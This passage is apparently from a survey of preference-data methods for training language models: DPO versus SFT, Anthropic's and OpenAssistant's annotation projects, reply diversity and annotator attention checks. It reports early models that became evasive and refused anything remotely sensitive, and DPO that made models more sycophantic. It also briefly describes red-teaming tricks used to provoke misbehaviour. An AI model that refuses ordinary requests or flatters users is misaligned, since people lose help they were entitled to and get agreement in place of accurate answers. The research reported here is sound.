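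Pan and colleagues also compared DPO with SFT. In one version of DPO, they kept the best replies as the chosen ones but used the model's own current replies as the rejected ones. They proved that for small β this is nearly the same as SFT on the chosen replies with a KL penalty. Swamy and colleagues proved a similar result for a simpler loss. The second and third columns of numbers below support this result. The last column comes from the earlier experiment and uses the worst of the five replies as the rejected one.

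| Benchmark | Before | SFT on the best replies | DPO, own replies rejected | DPO, worst replies rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.7 | 35.8 | 37.6 | 36.5 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 62.1 | 61.6 | 62.0 | 64.8 |
| IFEval | 74.3 | 74.1 | 74.5 | 77.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 57.1 | 58.0 | 62.2 |
| GSM8K | 76.8 | 79.5 | 79.7 | 80.4 |

This is one of the most direct comparisons because every trained model learned from the same good replies. SFT alone produced nearly all of the improvement on AlpacaEval 2. Training models to avoid bad replies as well added 3 to 5 points on MMLU, IFEval and TruthfulQA. On the much smaller Open Assistant dataset, including the bad replies helped by 2.4 points at most, and SFT alone did slightly better on GSM8K. Good demonstrations achieved a lot by themselves here, but the rejected replies mattered more than the paper's emphasis on the chosen ones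 would suggest.

### What the DPO formula predicts

The theory in the same paper supports Geng and colleagues more than it might seem to. Pan and colleagues show that if the chosen and rejected replies are drawn independently, perfect DPO training produces a model with

π(y | x) ∝ [π_chosen(y | x) / π_rejected(y | x)]^(1/β) × π_start(y | x).

Here π_chosen and π_rejected are a reply's probabilities among the chosen and rejected replies, and π_start is the starting model. With β = 0.1, the ratio is raised to the tenth power. A reply that is 1.2 times as common among the chosen replies as among the rejected becomes 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2 times as likely, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

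Suppose a model can give only three of the bread replies: the good one (A), the short one (B) and the harmful one (D).

| Reply | Starting model | Among chosen | Among rejected | Ratio | Ratio to the tenth power | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 24% | 20% | 1.2 | 6.19 | 79% |
| B | 40% | 40% | 40% | 1.0 | 1.00 | 17% |
| D | 30% | 36% | 40% | 0.9 | 0.35 | 4% |

The chosen replies are worse than the model's own, with A less common and D more common. SFT on them would lower the share of A from 30% to 24%, but DPO raises it to 79% because A is still more common among the chosen replies than among the rejected ones. Geng and colleagues found this effect.

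Pan and colleagues nevertheless call it unreasonable to expect a model to become much better than its chosen replies. They support this with the special case in which β = 1 and the rejected replies come from the starting model. The formula then gives exactly the distribution of the chosen replies, so DPO amounts to imitation. With the usual small β, however, the model can go well beyond the chosen replies under the formula. Real training stops long before the formula's end point, so the 79% is not a forecast.

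### Replies that nobody compared

Another of their theorems seems to rule out such gains. According to it, a DPO step doesn't change the probability of a good reply that never appears in the data. If so, DPO could only select among the replies in the data.

The proof treats the model as a table with a separate entry for every possible reply, and updates each entry on its own. A language model can't update replies independently, for two reasons. Probabilities must add up to 1, so if A rises from 20% to 30% and D falls from 20% to 15%, the other replies together must fall from 60% to 55%. More importantly, a neural network uses the same weights for every reply, so an update that makes "stir in fresh yeast" more likely in one answer will also make it more likely in answers that nobody has written yet.

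The experiment with headings is a clear counterexample to the theorem. The training replies had two or three headings, and the trained model wrote 81. The theorem does hold in a weaker sense, because DPO does not directly train the model towards a reply that is missing from the data. Any change towards such a reply depends on how the network generalizes from similar replies, which can improve its output or, as with the headings, exaggerate a feature absurdly.

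### How far the two papers disagree

Both papers found that pairs of weak replies can help. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, even choosing low-quality UltraFeedback replies over the worst ones doubled the score on AlpacaEval 2. Both also found that widening the quality gap between chosen and rejected replies helps little once the gap is large enough. Geng and colleagues agree that the gain is limited when the chosen replies are much worse than the model's own.

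The real disagreement is about chosen replies that are better than the model's own. Geng and colleagues found that further improvements in quality hardly mattered, while Pan and colleagues found a steady rise. Some of this difference is probably due to the measure. Pan and colleagues' clearest gains are on AlpacaEval 2, and an 8.7-point gain on one of 11 benchmarks would raise the average by only 0.8 points. The papers also define quality differently. One compares whole models, and the other picks the best of several replies to each prompt, which may give better examples than any single model can.

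The effect of data quality also depends on the training method. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO with RLHF on a very small model with 160 million parameters. Replacing half of the high-quality pairs with ordinary ones made DPO worse but left RLHF almost unchanged, probably because RLHF trains the model on newly generated replies, while DPO trains it on the replies in the data.

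To fix this, they dropped every pair whose chosen reply scored lower on a reward model than the model's own reply. On a dataset of requests for help, this raised the win rate against the SFT model from 54% to 63%, as judged by GPT-4o. The filter would remove many of the weak pairs that Geng and colleagues used successfully. The two results may be compatible, because each ordinary pair in the small-model experiment consisted of two replies from the same model, which may often have been too similar for a model to learn much from.

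### Replications with mixed results

Developers soon used weak pairs. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes how imitating a stronger model's replies had stopped helping. The developers then got further gains by pairing those replies with much worse ones and training on the pairs with DPO.

*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reports that reusing the Olmo 3 pairs at first made the model worse. The model sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. Part of the problem was that a mechanism for spreading work evenly among the experts kept changing which ones were chosen during DPO. For 54% of tokens, the most important expert was no longer the same as after SFT. Switching the mechanism off reduced this to 5%, and DPO then improved the replies. A failed replication therefore doesn't always mean that the pairs are bad.

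*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison for mathematical reasoning with an 8B model. SFT made the model worse when the solutions came from a weak 7B model and better when they came from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. DPO gave similar gains with both sources, even though the weak pairs were simply a 7B model's solutions ranked above a 3B model's, while the strong pairs were correct answers ranked above incorrect ones.

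A further test by the same team complicates this result. They took solutions from a single model and trained on preference pairs covering all four combinations of correct and incorrect answers. Accuracy rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0% in every case. Preferring correct answers to incorrect ones worked best, but the reverse also helped. The researchers conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning, not the final answer. DPO on any such pairs may also have some general benefit, though reversed labels did not help in the experiments by Geng and colleagues.

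The most direct challenge came in October 2026 from *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, by Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues. They took a dataset of replies from many models, with labels from an AI judge, and replaced the replies with pairs from one larger and one smaller model. They trained OLMo2-1B-SFT, the model for which the dataset was made, on the original data and on the replacements. The original data raised its average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points. Data from five different pairs of models changed the score by −0.14 points on average, and the best of the five raised it by only 0.67. When six other models were trained on data from one of these pairs, three improved slightly and three got worse. All six did better with the original data.

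Their explanation is that two fixed models differ in style as well as quality, and that the style gives the answer away. Let p_c be the share of replies by the larger model with some feature, such as bullet points, and p_r the share by the smaller model. A rule that looks only at this feature identifies the chosen reply with a probability of

1/2 + |p_c − p_r| / 2.

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its replies and the smaller one in 30%, a rule that picks the reply with bullet points, and guesses when both or neither have them, will choose the larger model's reply 75% of the time without considering the content of either reply. More data doesn't help, because the same two models write every pair.

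In the actual data, stylistic features often revealed which reply was the chosen one. In one pairing of Qwen models, the chosen reply was longer in 82% of cases, against 55% in the original dataset. For two other pairings, a simple classifier given only the formatting of maths answers could separate the two models well in one case and perfectly in the other. During DPO, the models learned to tell chosen from rejected replies much more reliably than with the original data, but their benchmark scores did not improve to match. The explanation fits these results but is unproven, because the team did not remove the style differences and train again.

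Their study shows that the method doesn't work reliably for every pair of models of different sizes. It doesn't contradict the earlier successes, because it did not include the Qwen 2.5 pair that had worked best for Tülu, and most of the models it trained had already been through more than SFT. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) gives another example, in which training a stronger model to prefer a 7B model's answers to a 3B model's lowered its score on a question-answering benchmark by 1.3 points.

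Comparisons can also teach models unintended habits. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that DPO on pairs of replies from a larger and a smaller model can make a model more likely to agree with users, even when the training prompts have nothing to do with agreement. This may happen because the DPO formula gives any trait that is slightly more common among the chosen replies the same boost as reply A in the table above, whether or not the trait makes a reply better.

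Using more models to write the replies reduces this risk, since no single style then always wins. When Curci and colleagues used nine models without a judge, the average gain rose for three of four trained models, for example from 0.82 to 2.00 points for Gemma-2-2B. The original dataset, in which a judge had compared the individual replies, still produced a larger gain of 3.83 points.

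## What makes an annotated conversation good training data?

In a conversation, annotators write the prompts as well as judge the replies, and each choice affects what they ask next. Someone who asks about the bread dough and prefers reply B to reply D can continue with "It's somewhere warm now, but it smells of alcohol. Is that normal?" A list of isolated prompts would not contain this message, because it only makes sense after reply B.

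For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built a large dataset using a chat window that showed two replies at every turn. The annotator picked one and continued the conversation from it by writing the next message. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

This steering makes the later turns realistic but biases them. If annotators always continue from the better reply, the data will contain few conversations that have already gone wrong, and so few examples from which the model can learn to recover from its own mistakes.

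It isn't clear how many turns an annotated conversation needs. Bai and colleagues found that their reward model predicted annotators' choices slightly better at the first turn than at later turns, where its accuracy stayed about the same. Later turns are therefore not much harder to learn from, but the team did not test whether comparisons from long conversations train a better model than the same number of first-turn comparisons.

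For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues used a cheaper method. They took the users' messages from existing ChatGPT conversations, had other models write new replies for the earlier turns, and asked annotators to compare only the last reply. This gives long contexts, 3.5 turns on average, but the annotators don't steer the conversation. A user's follow-up may also refer to something in ChatGPT's original reply that the new reply leaves out.

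### Who wrote Anthropic's conversations

Bai and colleagues recruited most of their annotators on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and accepted only US workers with its "master" qualification. About 20 people produced roughly 80% of the early data. The researchers read their conversations and kept working with those whose writing was the most sophisticated and varied. They also hired freelancers through Upwork, which brought the regular group to about 30. It was easier to encourage careful conversations on Upwork because it allowed hourly pay, while MTurk workers were paid by the task and worked much faster.

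The researchers chose annotators for their writing rather than their labels, expecting that people who hold interesting conversations would also be better judges of replies. Their own checks did not support this. When annotators reviewed each other's conversations, how well they reviewed did not match the researchers' opinion of their conversations. On about 320 comparisons, the researchers and annotators agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

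Low agreement did not always mean poor work, however. Annotators who often raised difficult topics tended to have lower agreement, because the replies were harder to tell apart. A project that keeps only the annotators with the highest agreement could lose the people who write its most useful prompts.

The instructions gave some worked examples but mostly let annotators decide what "helpful" meant. One example used a question about introducing a new dog to a cat. A good reply gave correct advice and suggested consulting a professional if problems arose, while bad replies cited an invented website or claimed that the model had a son who kept pets. If both replies had serious problems, annotators were to give a weak preference, and the team excluded the weakest preferences from the data.

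The instructions also said that lying isn't helpful and asked annotators to check facts, but annotators often preferred replies with broken links. Similarly, in its three most confident mistakes on a separate test, the reward model scored a thorough but misleading answer above one that admitted ignorance. The researchers had written at least the worst of these misleading answers themselves, so that answer may have been unlike anything in the training data.

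### Looking for failures, and a model that became evasive

Ordinary requests rarely reveal how a model behaves when someone tries to misuse it, so Bai and colleagues also collected red-teaming conversations, in which annotators tried to make the model misbehave. The researchers suggested tricks such as thanking the model for yesterday's advice on robbing a bank and asking for more. They also suggested asking why machine screws are important when cooking pasta, to see whether the model would correct the mistake.

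| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Early model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best of several replies, usually 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, updated about weekly | 22,000 | 0 |

Helpfulness data and red-teaming data conflict. A reward model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful reply, and one trained only on red-teaming did much worse than chance at picking the more helpful one. This makes sense, because the most helpful answer to someone planning a bank robbery is also the most harmful. Reward models trained on both kinds of data could learn to pick both the more helpful and the less harmful reply, and the conflict affected larger models less. When the team gave the red-teaming data ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the smallest model but only 1.5% for the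 largest.

Some early dialogue models trained with this data became evasive. They gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to anyone who expressed the slightest displeasure. The researchers think these models had learned too much about avoiding harm and too little about helping. Refusing is easy to learn because "I can't answer that" earns a high score on almost any harmful request.

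The data collection method made this worse. In red-teaming conversations, annotators picked the more harmful reply to explore how badly the model might behave, and the conversation continued from that reply. The model could learn what to avoid from this data, but beyond the first turn there were few examples of a skilful response, such as explaining why a request is harmful and trying to talk the person out of it.

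The team partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. They recommend that other projects have annotators choose the better reply in red-teaming conversations too. But in early trials, some annotators were confused about having to provoke harmful replies and then pick the least harmful one, and made mistakes.

Red-teaming had the intended effect. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, reports that models trained on both helpfulness and red-teaming data were significantly more harmless than models trained only on helpfulness data. Annotators preferred the final model's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though Bai and colleagues warn that many of the writers' prompts were too easy to reveal the model's weaknesses.

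### Fresh replies from the current model

A reward model is least reliable for replies better than those it was trained on, and a successful dialogue model soon produces such replies. Bai and colleagues therefore updated both models about once a week for five weeks. Each time, they collected comparisons of replies from their best dialogue model, added these to the old data, and then trained a new reward model and a new dialogue model. Reinforcement learning tends to make replies less varied, so they kept several versions of the dialogue model in the chat window at once.

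The replies became harder to compare as they improved. The final reward model agreed with annotators on 74% of comparisons between the early model's replies, 70% between replies chosen as the best of several, and 67% between the updated models' replies.

To check that the fresh replies themselves mattered, not just the added data, the team ran a controlled experiment on helpfulness. They trained one dialogue model using 44,000 comparisons of the early model's replies, and another using about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three sources. Annotators clearly preferred the second model.

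This comparison is stronger evidence than exists for most other properties of a good conversation, because the amount of data and the training settings were the same. It does not separate the effects of the weekly updates and the best-of-several replies, which made up another third of the data. The annotators had probably also improved by the time they produced the later data.

### OpenAssistant's conversation trees

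OpenAssistant was a volunteer project to build a public dataset for training dialogue models. As Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues (2023) describe in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, people wrote nearly all the messages, including the assistant's. The project arranged the messages in trees. An opening prompt can have several replies, each reply can have its own follow-up, and any path down from the opening prompt is a conversation. If the bread question is the opening prompt, replies A and B form two branches, and someone can follow up on B alone by asking about the smell of alcohol.

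The conversation tree lets a project divide the work into small tasks. One volunteer writes a prompt, others answer it, and still others rank the answers or rate their quality. Someone who leaves after five minutes may still have completed a task. But nobody directs a whole conversation, and the person who writes a follow-up may not have the problem that the first person asked about.

Over 13,500 volunteers produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. Those messages form 66,497 conversation trees, but 52,159 of the trees consist of only an opening prompt. The 10,968 completed trees contain 92,365 messages, or about eight each.

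The guidelines were more specific than Anthropic's. Volunteers were to put factual accuracy and helpfulness first, and not to rank replies by length or by their own beliefs. A reply that admits to not knowing should rank below a correct reply but above an incorrect one, so for the bread question, "I don't know" would go below B and above D. That rule addresses the mistake that Anthropic's reward model made most confidently.

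Several volunteers ranked each set of replies, and the project combined their rankings with a variant of Tideman's method, a voting rule also known as ranked pairs. The method counts how many volunteers preferred each reply in every pair, then accepts the results from strongest to weakest, skipping any that would create a cycle.

| Volunteers | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | X, Y, Z |
| 2 | Y, Z, X |
| 2 | Z, X, Y |

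X beats Y by 5 votes to 2, Y beats Z by 5 to 2, and Z beats X by 4 to 3, which forms a cycle. The method accepts the two 5–2 results and skips the 4–3 result, so the final order is X, Y, Z. This order doesn't show how divided the volunteers were. If a reward model were trained on it, X above Z would count the same as any other preference, although four of the seven volunteers preferred Z to X.

The trained models improved only modestly on standard tests. The table shows average scores across seven tests of reading and common sense, along with a chatbot Elo rating.

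| Model | Standard tests | Chatbot rating |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B, pretrained | 60.33 | – |
| Pythia 12B, SFT | 60.28 | 997 |
| Falcon 40B, pretrained | 72.29 | – |
| Falcon 40B, SFT on top-ranked conversations | 74.04 | 1192 |
| LLaMA 65B, pretrained | 67.24 | – |
| LLaMA 30B, SFT | 68.03 | 979 |
| LLaMA 30B, RLHF | 68.51 | 1068 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | – | 1110 |

Köpf and colleagues describe the gains over the pretrained models as consistent, but Pythia did not improve. Standard tests measure little of what a model can learn from conversations, such as asking a useful question or responding to a correction. RLHF raised LLaMA's chatbot rating by 89 points, which corresponds to beating the version without RLHF about 63% of the time, but its score on a programming test fell from 0.20 to 0.15.

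These gains from RLHF were less uniform than InstructGPT's. Köpf and colleagues suspect this was partly because volunteers had ranked replies written by people, while InstructGPT's annotators had ranked replies from the model being trained. A reward model trained without examples of the dialogue model's typical mistakes may not penalise them. This explanation fits Anthropic's experiment with fresh replies, but Köpf and colleagues did not test it.

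Of the volunteers who answered a survey, 89% identified as male and the median age was 26. A small number of volunteers wrote much of the data, so the rankings may reflect their interests and values more than those of future users.

### Candidates that are too alike

A wider range of annotators cannot help if the replies they compare are all similar. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model almost always gives secular replies, annotators can't express a preference for a religious one.

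If a model gives a religious reply 4% of the time, two independent replies will include exactly one religious reply in only 2 × 0.04 × 0.96 = 7.7% of cases, and four will include at least one in 1 − 0.96⁴ = 15%. Most comparisons would therefore contain no information about whether people prefer religious replies, however many people made them.

The researchers, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to find out how common the problem is. Each person saw everyday chatbot prompts with four replies. Three were chosen by hand to express one value, its opposite, or a balance of the two, and the fourth was an ordinary reply from a Llama model. The main analysis used two scales from research on global values, one running from traditional to secular and rational values and the other from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression.

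People's preferences varied widely in every country. Almost all the English replies from 21 language models leaned towards secular values and self-expression, but only 41% of the human preference scores fell in that range. When a model generated four independent replies, at least one expressed traditional values in 15% of cases on average, and at least one expressed survival values in 30%.

The 41% figure may overstate people's dissatisfaction with ordinary replies, because the main analysis excluded every case in which someone chose the ordinary Llama reply. Most people's scores were also near the middle of both scales.

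Zhang and colleagues call their remedy negatively correlated sampling. It makes each kind of reply less likely once the set already includes one like it. They do this by asking one model to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values". This raised the share of sets with a traditional reply from 15% to 60%, and with a survival reply from 30% to 53%.

They then tested whether models could learn from such sets. Using prompts from PRISM, an earlier public dataset, they had an AI judge choose the reply that best expressed a given value. They trained two Llama models on these choices with SFT, DPO and a reinforcement-learning method. Models trained on independent replies expressed the value better than the original model only about half the time, as chance would predict, while those trained on negatively correlated replies did so about 70% to 90% of the time. Asking one model for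 varied replies worked much better than collecting independent replies from 21 models.

The same AI judge labelled the training data and graded the results, so the experiment shows that a model can learn a preference from varied replies, but not that people would like the trained model better. The method has also been tested only on values. If a model had to give four different answers to the bread question, some of them might be wrong.

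Zhang and colleagues used this method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Annotators chose among four replies at each of two to four turns and wrote every message after the opening prompt. They received training and attention checks, and earned $28 to $90 an hour. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The data include individual choices by at least ten people for each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see disagreements that a merged ranking would hide.

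### Difficult prompts need capable judges

Harder prompts can reveal differences between stronger and weaker models, but only if annotators notice them. In 2021, Askell and colleagues had MTurk workers make about 6,000 pairwise comparisons between language models of different sizes. The models' Elo scores rose steadily with size from 197 million to 13 billion parameters, then hardly changed between 13 billion and 52 billion.

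The researchers did not believe the two largest models were equally capable. They blamed the annotators' training and incentives, since the annotators had received only simple instructions and had a reason to finish quickly. This explanation is plausible, but the team did not repeat the test with better-trained or better-paid annotators. The annotators also chose their own topics, and easy questions may have given the largest model little chance to do better.

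Projects have since recruited more specialists. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues required annotators to have a relevant degree for science prompts, software engineering work experience for code, and fluency for other languages. Annotators could search the internet but not use language models. Agreement after filtering was 0.894 for science and 0.897 for code, close to the 0.896 for general prompts, although the specialists' tasks were probably harder.

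These results do not show how much expertise improves a trained model, because the prompts and annotators changed at the same time. There is still a good argument for expertise. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) notes that reward models already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, so only the best annotations can improve them further. However, people who know enough to judge long replies are hard to hire and work slowly.

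*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), a test of business advice, shows how slow expert ranking can be. Its 47 experts wrote 413 questions based on cases from their own careers. They had to revise each question, its checklist of requirements, or both until a small current model met no more than 60% of the requirements, which took about 30 attempts on average. Two experts then scored and ranked six leading models' replies to each question. The replies averaged about 7,500 words, and judging all six took around five hours. At that rate, ranking replies to as many prompts as InstructGPT used would take 165,000 hours.

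The experts could tell current models apart. The models' average ranks ran from 2.13 for Anthropic's Fable 5 to 4.87 for Mistral Large, and the difference in scores between each model and the next was far too large to be chance. About 100 questions would have been enough to establish the order. But two experts put only about 67% of pairs of replies in the same order (a rank correlation of 0.34), so one expert's ranking is weak evidence about a single set of replies, even though hundreds of rankings together give a clear result.

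For 33 of the questions, the authors also wrote their own answers. Experts ranked the human answer above every model's reply 74% of the time, without knowing which answer was human. On some difficult tasks, experts can still write better answers than leading models do, and can recognise those answers as better. The comparison favours people somewhat, because the team had selected questions on which a model did poorly.

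People find some qualities easier to judge than others. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), a study of healthcare chatbots, participants found accuracy hard to assess but were more confident about clarity, relevance and conciseness. They still penalised missing information and even subtle factual errors that AI judges tended to overlook.

Even specialists can't judge replies on every subject. For *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), an experienced annotator and a specialist in code and mathematics checked replies that a model had revised. They marked some examples as "unfamiliar" and said they could not rule out that the revisions had introduced new faults. Conversations on many subjects therefore need annotators with different expertise and a way for them to say when they can't judge a reply.

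## How is an annotator's attention measured?

Even an expert can skim, and a hurried ranking looks the same in the data as one made after ten minutes of careful reading. A project can check some labels, such as whether a photograph shows a cat, against the right answers, but preferences have no answer key. If two annotators rank bread replies C and D in opposite orders, one of them may have been careless, or they may disagree.

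In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) define an annotator's attentiveness, η, as the share of items the annotator judges with care, and treat it as something a project can estimate. In their model, a careful judgement favours the first reply with probability p, the share of all people who would prefer that reply, and the other judgements are coin flips. With η = 0.8 and p = 0.9, the annotator picks the first reply 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82% of the time. A fully attentive annotator would also pick the first reply 82% of the time if 82% of people preferred it, so a project can't distinguish inattention from difficulty using the labels alone. The model also assumes that η is the same for every item, although people tire and are tempted to skim long replies.

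Developers also can't measure an annotator's attention from the finished dialogue model, because they pool the labels of many annotators, often with AI-generated data, and can't trace a weakness in the model back to one person. To estimate η, they need extra information, such as a few items with known answers, other people's labels, or a second answer from the same annotator.

### Attention checks

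An attention check is an item that has a right answer. For the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang and colleagues trained every annotator on ten tasks, and 9.4% of the training tasks were attention checks. In their example, the prompt is a request for an essay for a high-school science project. One reply is an essay, and the other three are about a recipe, a joke and booking a cruise. The team removed anyone who failed two or more checks. Annotators trained in groups of 500, and a group could start the main work only when it had passed at least 85% of its checks.

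Someone who picks at random among four replies passes a quarter of the checks, so if η is the share of items read carefully, the expected pass rate is η + (1 − η)/4. A pass rate of 85% therefore implies an average η of 0.8. That average could come from 500 people who each skim a fifth of the items, or from 400 careful people and 100 who click at random. Individual results are even less informative, because the average person did ten tasks and only 9.4% of tasks were checks, so each person saw about one.

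Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026), in *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, used more checks per person. They paid people $10 an hour to rate the distress in 30 Reddit posts as none, mild, or moderate and above. Three items in each set of 30 told the reader which label to select, and the researchers discarded the work of anyone who failed two of the three. If inattentive people choose among the three labels at random, this rule has the following chance of catching them.

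| Attentiveness η | Passes a single check | Fails at least two of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 26% |
| 0.8 | 87% | 5% |

A quarter of the annotators who read nothing would pass, as would nearly all of those who skim a fifth of the items. More checks would catch more of them, but attention checks are much easier than ranking replies. An annotator who skims can see that a recipe isn't a science essay and still miss the boiling water in reply D.

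Asking annotators to explain their choices in writing is a harder test of attention. In Zhang and colleagues' training phase, annotators explained every choice, and auditors rated the explanations in a random sample of more than 1,000 conversations. A group could move on only if at least 85% of its explanations were of medium or high quality. In the main phase, annotators explained 28% of their choices. The team removed people who repeatedly gave poor reasons, pasted in text or seemed to be using AI. More than 350 people were removed after failing several checks of various kinds.

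A good reason shows that the annotator read at least part of the replies, though people can also make up a reason after a hasty choice. A poor reason doesn't prove inattention, because annotators in all five countries had to write in English for the auditors, and some may have judged carefully but explained themselves badly.

Removing annotators after they have done the work is expensive. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) describes a project in which crowd workers decided whether "they" referred to one person or several. The researchers had to exclude 23 of the 41 workers but still pay them, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. Local students would have been cheaper, at $68.75 per 100 examples, and were more accurate than crowd workers who described themselves as experts in English.

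Projects that learn from ordinary users can hardly plant checks in people's own conversations, so they have to infer attentiveness from the users' choices.

### Agreement between annotators

Without an answer key, a project can compare annotators with each other. Suppose two people judge the same 100 comparisons, with these results:

| | Second annotator picks left | Second annotator picks right |
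|---|---|---|
| First annotator picks left | 40 | 10 |
| First annotator picks right | 10 | 40 |

Their raw agreement is 80%, but two people flipping coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here κ = (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Chance agreement depends on how often each person uses each label. If both picked left 90 times out of 100, chance would produce 82% agreement, and a raw agreement of 90% would give a kappa of only 0.44. Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend the idea to more than two annotators.

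Kappa corrects for luck but not for difficulty. Suppose that the more popular reply is equally often on the left and on the right, that a share p of people prefer it in every pair, and that both annotators have attentiveness η. The model above then gives

κ = η²(2p − 1)².

| People who prefer the popular reply | κ if both are fully attentive | κ if both have η = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.81 | 0.52 |
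| 80% | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 60% | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Two perfectly careful annotators hardly agree more often than chance on close calls, with a kappa of 0.04 on the closest pairs. Two annotators who judge only 30% of the items with care would reach a higher kappa, 0.07, on the clearest pairs. A project that removes annotators for low agreement without considering which items they judged may therefore remove the wrong people.

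In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English and psychology compared 60 pairs of AI-written short stories and answered six questions about each pair, such as which story was more engaging. Two students gave the same answer 53.9% of the time on average, and kappa was about 0.07. Fully attentive readers would produce this result if opinion split about 63 to 37 on every pair, but inattentive readers could also produce it on pairs on which attentive readers would agree more often.

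The paper attributes the disagreement to taste. For six of the seven students, the overall choice closely followed their answer on at least one specific quality, and the students differed in which qualities mattered most. But someone who picked a story at random and then favoured it on every question would also look consistent. The paper also names three pairs on which all seven agreed. This is only weak evidence of care, because seven people flipping coins would all agree on about one pair in 60.

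Comparing agreement on easy and hard items helps distinguish inattention from difficulty, because difficulty reduces agreement mainly on hard items, while inattention reduces it on easy ones too. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) had six crowd workers label German TikTok comments as hostile to immigrants or not. Pairs of workers agreed on 56% to 69% of comments about contested topics, but on more than 90% of the clear-cut ones, a rate they could not have reached by mostly guessing.

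In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 crowd workers labelled texts from 14 earlier papers, half of them chosen as easy and half as hard. The workers disagreed more on ambiguous texts, but their agreement with the other human annotators was low even on tasks where those annotators agreed well with each other. Ambiguity can't explain that low agreement, but either inattention or poor training could.

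The wording of the question also affects agreement. When Hakimi and colleagues asked annotators for a single overall judgement in a first pilot, kappa was only 0.175. They then asked two separate questions, whether the comment mentioned immigrants or immigration policy and whether it was hostile, and Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.43 and 0.49. The low agreement in the pilot was therefore at least partly due to the question, and stricter attention checks would not have fixed it.

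### Expert audits

In an expert audit, someone the project trusts labels a sample of the annotator's items again. This can reveal errors that annotators share, such as a habit of choosing the longer reply, which agreement among them would hide. But experts have preferences too. Liu and colleagues write the expected rate of agreement as

1/2 + cη/2,

where c measures how strongly the annotator, when careful, and the expert lean the same way. It is 1 if both are certain and always agree, and 0 if either is undecided on every item.

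Bai and colleagues found 63% agreement between their researchers and annotators, which puts cη at 0.26. The annotators could have been fully attentive but had rather different preferences from the researchers (η = 1, c = 0.26), or they could have had exactly the same preferences but judged only about a quarter of the items with care (η = 0.26, c = 1). The truth was probably somewhere in between, but we can't tell where from the agreement rate alone.

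A larger audit reduces chance error. Liu and colleagues calculated how many items an expert would have to check to tell a fully attentive annotator from one below a threshold, such as η = 0.8. On three of four public preference datasets, the expert would need 100 to 500 items per annotator to reach reasonable error rates. The fourth dataset, Skywork, required far fewer because most of its pairs have a clear winner. These figures are optimistic because they assume the auditor knows what share of people would prefer each reply. Liu and colleagues used reward models to approximate those shares.

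If annotators each label 1,000 items a week, a weekly audit of several hundred items per person is hardly practical. Liu and colleagues point out that a company that could afford it could hire the experts to do the labelling instead, but would then need a way to check the experts. However, a project can spread an audit over several months, and catching someone who clicks at random takes far fewer items than telling 80% attentiveness from 100%.

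An audit needs fewer expert labels when it checks the data as a whole. Hakimi and colleagues combined their workers' labels by majority vote and had an expert label 120 of the same comments without seeing the majority label. The expert agreed with the majority on 88.3% of the comments, and on 96.3% of those where the workers were unanimous. The expert also agreed with individual workers (average κ = 0.65) more than the workers agreed with one another (0.47). This supports using the majority label, but 120 comments divided among six workers are too few to measure any one worker's attentiveness precisely. The labels also followed a written definition of hostility, which makes an expert's answer more authoritative than it would be for a preference.

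### Asking the same question twice

Liu and colleagues propose monitoring self-consistency, which doesn't depend on anyone else's preferences. The project repeats some items after a while and counts how often the annotator's two answers match. An annotator who guesses matches half the time. One who judges with care matches with probability 1 − δ/2, where δ measures how much careful people waver. The overall rate is

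1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2.

With η = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the answers match 86% of the time. Turning the formula round gives the estimate

η = (2 × match rate − 1) / (1 − δ).

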